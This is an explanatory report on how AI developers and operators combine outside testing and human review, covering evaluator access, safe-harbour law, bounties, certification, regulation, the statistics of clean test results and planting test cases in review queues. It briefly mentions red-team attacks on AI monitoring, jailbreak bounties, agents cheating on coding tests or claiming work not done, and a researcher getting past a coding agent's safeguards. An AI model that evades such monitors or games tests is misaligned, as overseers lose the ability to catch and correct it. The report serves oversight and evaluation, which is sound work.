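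Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that testers should publish their evidence and let other scientists form their own views, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay adds that without published evidence, nobody can tell a thorough tester from a friendly one. Competing companies also learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents.

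If a company cannot publish the evidence, a second outside group could read the same unredacted material and say whether it reaches the same conclusion as METR. That would not meet Cotra's standard, but it would at least test METR's judgement.

METR's employee-level access terms may allow more disclosure in future. McCandlish says the November study began well before that arrangement and is separate from it. The categories Anthropic may redact under the new terms do not obviously include evidence about the pace of research, but the lists in UA.News and in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* give examples and may be incomplete. Anthropic also regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. METR's first report under the new terms should show how narrow the categories are.

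### Government institutes and uninvited researchers

Government testers such as CAISI and UK AISI do not need a developer's money, and they can use secret intelligence about real attackers. But they may face political pressure, and they depend on developers for early access. That dependence can limit a test even when both sides are cooperating. For example, UK AISI could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured.

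Uninvited researchers can test a public product without asking, choose their own methods and publish the results. They may find what a commissioned test misses, as the security researcher in Heaton's account did with Claude Code's auto mode. But they cannot see the model's full reasoning or the company's records, and they usually cannot tell whether the model or a filter blocked an attack.

These researchers also take legal risks. Many terms of service forbid trying to get around safeguards, so a company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research and not to suspend the accounts used for it. The second promise matters because an account ban can end a study without a lawsuit.

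Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. Companies can still sue. Because the policy concerns security flaws, it is also unclear how far it helps people who study dangerous advice or discrimination. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for some researchers, because signatories agree not to retaliate against approved outside evaluators who follow its rules.

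A company that wanted to protect researchers could start by publishing a short policy that lists the permitted tests, gives an address for reports and sets a date after which researchers may publish their findings. The policy should exclude attacks on other customers' data and allow time to fix dangerous flaws.

Bug bounties are narrower in scope, with the company paying anyone who finds a specified kind of flaw. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent past all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions. Applicants needed approval and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Because a bounty pays for success, it gives researchers a strong reason to try hard but little reason to document ordinary failures or measure how often they occur. If nobody claims the money, the safeguards may be strong or the prize may be too small.

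### Certificates and insurance for business agents

A company buying an invoice agent is more likely to see a certificate than a METR report. AIUC-1, a standard for business agents, requires alerts for reviewers and regular outside tests. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

The business seeking the certificate pays the auditor, as is common in other kinds of audit. This can work if the auditor would lose its accreditation for passing bad products, but it still gives the auditor a reason to be lenient with a client who could take next year's work elsewhere.

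A certificate is evidence that the agent met the standard when the auditor tested it, but it does not guarantee that the agent will, for example, call a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details. A buyer should ask for the report behind the certificate and check that it covers the same agent, model version, tools and permissions. If the auditor tested an agent that could only read invoices, the result is weak evidence about one that can pay them.

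Insurance gives the insurer a direct financial stake in an agent's failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 standard, links it to insurance for agents. If an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Halving that chance through testing and repairs would save the insurer $5,000 a year on average. Running and reading the invoice test described earlier would cost about $3,700, with the reader paid $100 an hour, so the test would narrowly pay for itself in the first year, excluding the cost of building the simulated company.

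The incentive is weaker if the organisation that sets the standard earns a commission on each policy while another company bears the losses. A policy may also exclude some losses. It might repay the invoice company for a fraudulent transfer but not for a fine, or pay nothing to an outsider whose website the agent attacked. The buyer needs to read the exclusions and the payment limit, because a low premium could mean that the insurer trusts the agent or that the policy covers little.

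### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The act does not require an outside evaluator, but the voluntary code of practice usually asks for one. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to find another way to show that it complies with the act.

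California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires an outside audit, unlike the Illinois law that Charnock and colleagues describe.

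These duties apply to the developers of leading models and would usually not require a business that builds an invoice agent on someone else's model to get an outside test.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement in 2026 to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That commitment leaves open what the evaluators may see and publish, and existing arrangements differ most on these terms.

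### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

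The main argument for compulsory testing is that it would fix the weakness METR describes in its own pilot. Companies could no longer withdraw silently, and testers would not have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. Every leading developer would also bear the cost of testing, so careful companies would not fall behind careless competitors.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026). The concern is that a large company can shape rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot. Limiting the duties to the few developers with the most capable models would address part of this concern, but not the worry that those developers would help choose the tests.

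Some people who want strict rules distrust Anthropic for a different reason, which is that it had earlier shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that Anthropic's bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei replied that Anthropic has supported costly safety measures, including a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. That record is relevant to Amodei's motives, but Congress can judge a clause on outside testing by its text.

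In an essay published before the November proposal, Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control are still too vague to verify cleanly. A law that required a pass or fail verdict now could produce confident reports based on weak methods. For now, it would be easier to justify requiring companies to let outsiders investigate and publish evidence. Lawmakers could add pass marks later for risks that testers can measure well.

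The waiting period also has to be long enough to complete the testing. METR's November study took about 11 weeks, or 77 days, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. Legislators would also need to decide who appoints the tester. If a regulator appointed the tester and paid for the work from a levy on developers, the company under test could not choose a lenient one.

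## How should an operator divide effort between outside tests and human review?

Most operators should do extensive outside testing before launch and after each important change, and put most of their effort into human review in between. The split depends on which harms the operator fears most and how much a passed test can miss.

### What a clean test rules out

An agent that passes 3,000 independent test runs could still fail about 1,000 times a day if it handles a million tasks. Let *p* be the chance of failure on each run. The agent passes all *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies:

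(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million, though the true rate may be far lower. Lowering the bound to 10 failures a day would take 300,000 clean runs, which would cost $300,000 at the $1 a run assumed for the invoice test.

Medical researchers use the same rule for trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety benchmarks. A model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, could still have a harm rate of 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on the benchmark 59% of the time.

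Real tests rarely meet the rule's assumptions. Runs are often not independent, because testers repeat tasks or write many versions of the same prompt. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. The table applies this rough correction to 3,000 clean runs, from 300 tasks tried ten times each.

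| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent runs | Failures a day still possible in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 300 | 10,000 |

When a test finds no failures to compare, the operator can't tell which row applies. The number of trials is even smaller for an expert attacker, since Kaur counts a hundred prompts that each build on the last as one trial.

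The test cases also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely. Failures missed in scoring also raise the bound in the first row, from 1,000 to 1,250 if the scoring program misses one in five.

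Developers do not always publish enough to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from several developers. It notes that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A 0% reported without a count could also be a rounded number. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns of a similar weakness in formal certificates for multi-step agents, which rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

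An operator can apply the same rule to a random sample of its own traffic, which avoids unrealistic cases because the conversations come from real customers using the current version. Reading 3,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or $7,500 at $30 an hour, compared with about $3,000 for 3,000 test runs that code can score. Reviewers will also miss some failures and find the rest only after they have happened.

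### When a result expires

A test result applies to the system that the tester used, and operators may not know when that system has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety report. Some model names also stay the same when the model changes. For example, "deepseek-chat" kept its name through ten documented releases in 19 months.

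The model can also stay the same while the system around it changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing an update in the configuration that users will get, including the agent's memory, tool rules and workflow. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service adds default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not, even when both offer the same model.

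These changes would justify a new test:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Everything |
| New system prompt or company policy | Tasks that the wording affects, and a fixed sample of the rest |
| New tool or wider permissions | Every harmful action that the change makes possible, with and without an attacker |
| New memory or document source | Hidden instructions and leaks of private data |
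| New group of users, country or language | Cases based on those users' real requests |
| New filter, monitor or approval rule | Known harmful cases and their harmless twins |
| Newly published attack | That attack and variations on it |

The last row applies even if the operator has changed nothing. UK AISI suggests retesting after outside advances, such as a new way around safeguards, as well as after fine-tuning or adding longer context windows. It starts with quick automated tests and moves to expert testing if the results are surprising or worrying. An operator could do the same, so that a small change to a prompt does not require weeks of work.

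There is no generally accepted retesting rule. The most specific published requirement is in AIUC-1, the standard for business agents. According to CompliancePoint, it requires outside experts to evaluate an agent's tool calls at least every three months. Testing at fixed intervals catches gradual changes that nobody noticed, but an agent that gets access to payments the day after a test should not go three months without another one.

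Abraham and Bucknall propose that what a developer must do after a change should depend on what has changed. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full retest, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a prompt, filter or tool would require disclosure. Their thresholds are only examples, and a developer could keep its scores steady on the chosen questions while behaviour changes elsewhere.

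The reason for a good result also affects how long it remains valid. METR's October 2026 finding of low risk at Anthropic rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so it might not hold for a more capable model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a developer expects its safety argument to remain valid, and why. Tests can also become outdated. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, includes the question of which events should lead the tester to reconsider the test, such as its questions leaking into training data.

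Old logs can reduce the work of some retests. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to replay recorded runs under a new approval rule up to the point where the rule would have acted differently. If the new rule stops the agent there, a good log can show what would have happened, but if the rule refuses one action and lets the agent try another, the log cannot show what the agent would have done next.

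In their experiment, 7,200 logged runs were not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two rules of the second kind. The researchers then restored saved copies of the test environment and reran only the runs that each rule would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many agent calls. The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent does not know about the new rule. To use it, an operator has to save those copies in advance and record when any harm occurred, since without the timing, no one can tell from the log whether an earlier stop would have prevented the harm.

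### Which check finds which harm

| Kind of harm | Check more likely to find it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and catastrophic | Outside test | The tester can stage the event before anyone is hurt |
| Common and minor | Review of a random sample | A modest sample will contain several examples |
| Slow to appear | Review that follows users over time | Most tests end too soon |
| Deliberately provoked | Outside test for known methods, review for new ones | Testers can attack repeatedly, but real attackers invent tricks |
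| Invisible to the flagging system | Review of a random sample | The sample does not depend on flags |

For rare catastrophes, an outside tester can find out whether the event is possible but not how often it will happen. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, even 10,000 test runs have a 90% chance of finding nothing. Skilled attacks are more informative. In Kaur's illustrative calculation, an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one. If that attack fails once, testers learn as much as they would from running about 4,400 ordinary prompts to look for a 1-in-1,000 harm and finding none. To know that an attack is this good, testers have to try it on a system they know is unsafe. Human reviewers would probably see their first example of such a catastrophe after it had happened.

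Slow harms are hard to catch with either check. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that an unsafe change to an agent can stay dormant until a later task activates it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how carefully the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. The 3/*n* rule doesn't account for either factor. A reviewer who reads one conversation with a lonely user may see nothing wrong, even if the user has withdrawn from friends over six months of similar conversations. An operator could look for this by reviewing conversations from the same random group of consenting users every few months.

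Harms that the flagging system cannot detect may not appear in overall statistics either. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test on synthetic financial audit documents, in which 100 sets each contained one planted error and 20 contained none. It reports that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, so the researchers could recognise the problem only because they knew where the errors were.

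Software can help reviewers find problems they did not know to look for. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that summarises agents' actions and highlights those that are unusually common in one group of runs, so that a person can decide whether those actions are harmful. The tool rediscovered known ways of cheating on coding tests. It would be less useful for a fault that affected every group equally, so an operator would still need to read some records at random.

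### Turning flags into test cases

When a reviewer confirms a harmful output, the operator can turn it into a test. Staff would remove personal details, rebuild the situation in a test environment and write a matching harmless case. They should also vary the wording and amounts, because otherwise a developer might fix only the original example. If all the new tests come from flags, they will miss the same failures the flagging system misses, so staff should also add tests based on failures found in random samples.

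No company appears to have published an example of passing its reviewers' confirmed flags to an outside tester. A few documented examples come close, such as the 52 real actions in Anthropic's test of Claude Code's classifier and the office tasks that Zhao and Lin drew from public incidents. *Enmo Safety* describes a research system in which one model takes harmful prompts that the safeguards handled correctly and writes harder versions of them. The system adds these to the pool it uses to improve the safeguards, but they do not come from human reviewers.

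### Planting known cases in the review queue

Outside testers can improve review by planting harmful cases and counting how many the company catches. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a campaign in which testers inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions to test Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic adopted the resulting recommendations. METR (2026) spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and left behind trajectories containing covert attacks, which could serve as test cases. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

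These exercises focused on automated monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who check what the monitors flag. The authors work at Apollo, which sells monitoring software and would benefit from more such tests, but the gap matters. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

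Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss, as well as the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Publishing only the time to first review would have made the response look very fast.

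Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. This gives screeners regular practice at spotting threats they almost never see. Screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many airports require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain.

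The same study shows how planted cases can mislead. Screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, often because the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would put it. Reviewers could just as easily spot a planted chatbot conversation if it came from an account with no history. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes covert checkpoint tests whose pass rates probably overstated screeners' real performance. The Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to check the results with independent tests. An AI company could likewise have outsiders write and plant the cases, while a few senior staff make sure that none leads to a real ban or police report.

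A test case planted directly in the review queue tests only the reviewer, while one planted in ordinary traffic also tests the monitor, the triage and the logging. The tester should also plant harmless cases, to catch a reviewer who marks everything as harmful.

### A customer-service agent built on another firm's model

In this hypothetical example, a retailer's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and can look up orders, give refunds of up to $100 and change delivery addresses. The retailer is most worried about an impostor redirecting a customer's parcel. It also expects smaller mistakes, such as wrong answers about returns.

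The developer's tests can help the retailer choose a model, because they can show how well each model resists hidden instructions and whether it tends to claim work it has not done. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must keep their model documentation up to date and give it on request to companies that build on their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The retailer should ask which version and safeguards the developer tested and how many separate tasks the test included. It should then use a fixed version of the model if it can, so that the model is not updated without warning.

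None of those tests covers the retailer's refund policy, its identity checks or the connection to its order system. The retailer's own staff can test refunds because they know the right answers. An outside tester is more useful for the impostor attacks, since the people who designed the identity check may not see how to get around it. Before hiring one, the retailer should read its contract with the developer. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

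If the tester makes 300 varied impostor attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At five real attempts a day, one could succeed every 20 days. The retailer would need about 55,000 test attempts without a success to lower that upper limit to one success in ten years, and impostors would change their methods long before then. The retailer would do better to have the order system reject any address change made without a code sent to the customer's phone. The tester can then concentrate on ways around the code, such as persuading the agent to change the phone number first.

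After launch, the retailer has one reviewer for 20 hours a week, enough to read 240 of the week's 14,000 conversations at five minutes each.

| Conversations | Number a week | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor or a customer | 140 | Correct mistakes and stop repeats |
| Unflagged, chosen at random | 95 | Find common faults and unexpected ones |
| Planted | Up to 5 | Measure how much the system catches |

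The random sample has an 85% chance of including a fault that affects 2% of conversations, so the reviewer will probably notice a wrong answer about returns within a week or two. The sample is much weaker evidence about serious failures. Even if the reviewer finds no serious failures in 12 weeks, there could still be about 37 a week, so the retailer still needs the phone code.

Over the same 12 weeks, the outside tester plants 60 harmful conversations. The monitor flags 48, and the reviewer correctly identifies 42 of those. Overall recall is 70%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 57% to 81%. The monitor missed 12 and the reviewer missed six, so the retailer should improve the monitor before paying for a second reviewer. If the reviewer takes three days to open a planted conversation about an address change and parcels leave within one day, delaying parcels with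 changed addresses would help more than improving the monitor or adding a reviewer.

The retailer should also read more random conversations for a few weeks after each important change, then gradually return to the usual number. Utah's prescription pilot similarly reduces its checks in stages. If there is money left over, $1,000 buys either 1,000 automated test runs or a review of about 400 conversations. The retailer should buy the test runs if it is about to let the agent give larger refunds. If the random sample keeps turning up faults that no test covers, the retailer should pay for more reading and write tests for what the reviewer finds.
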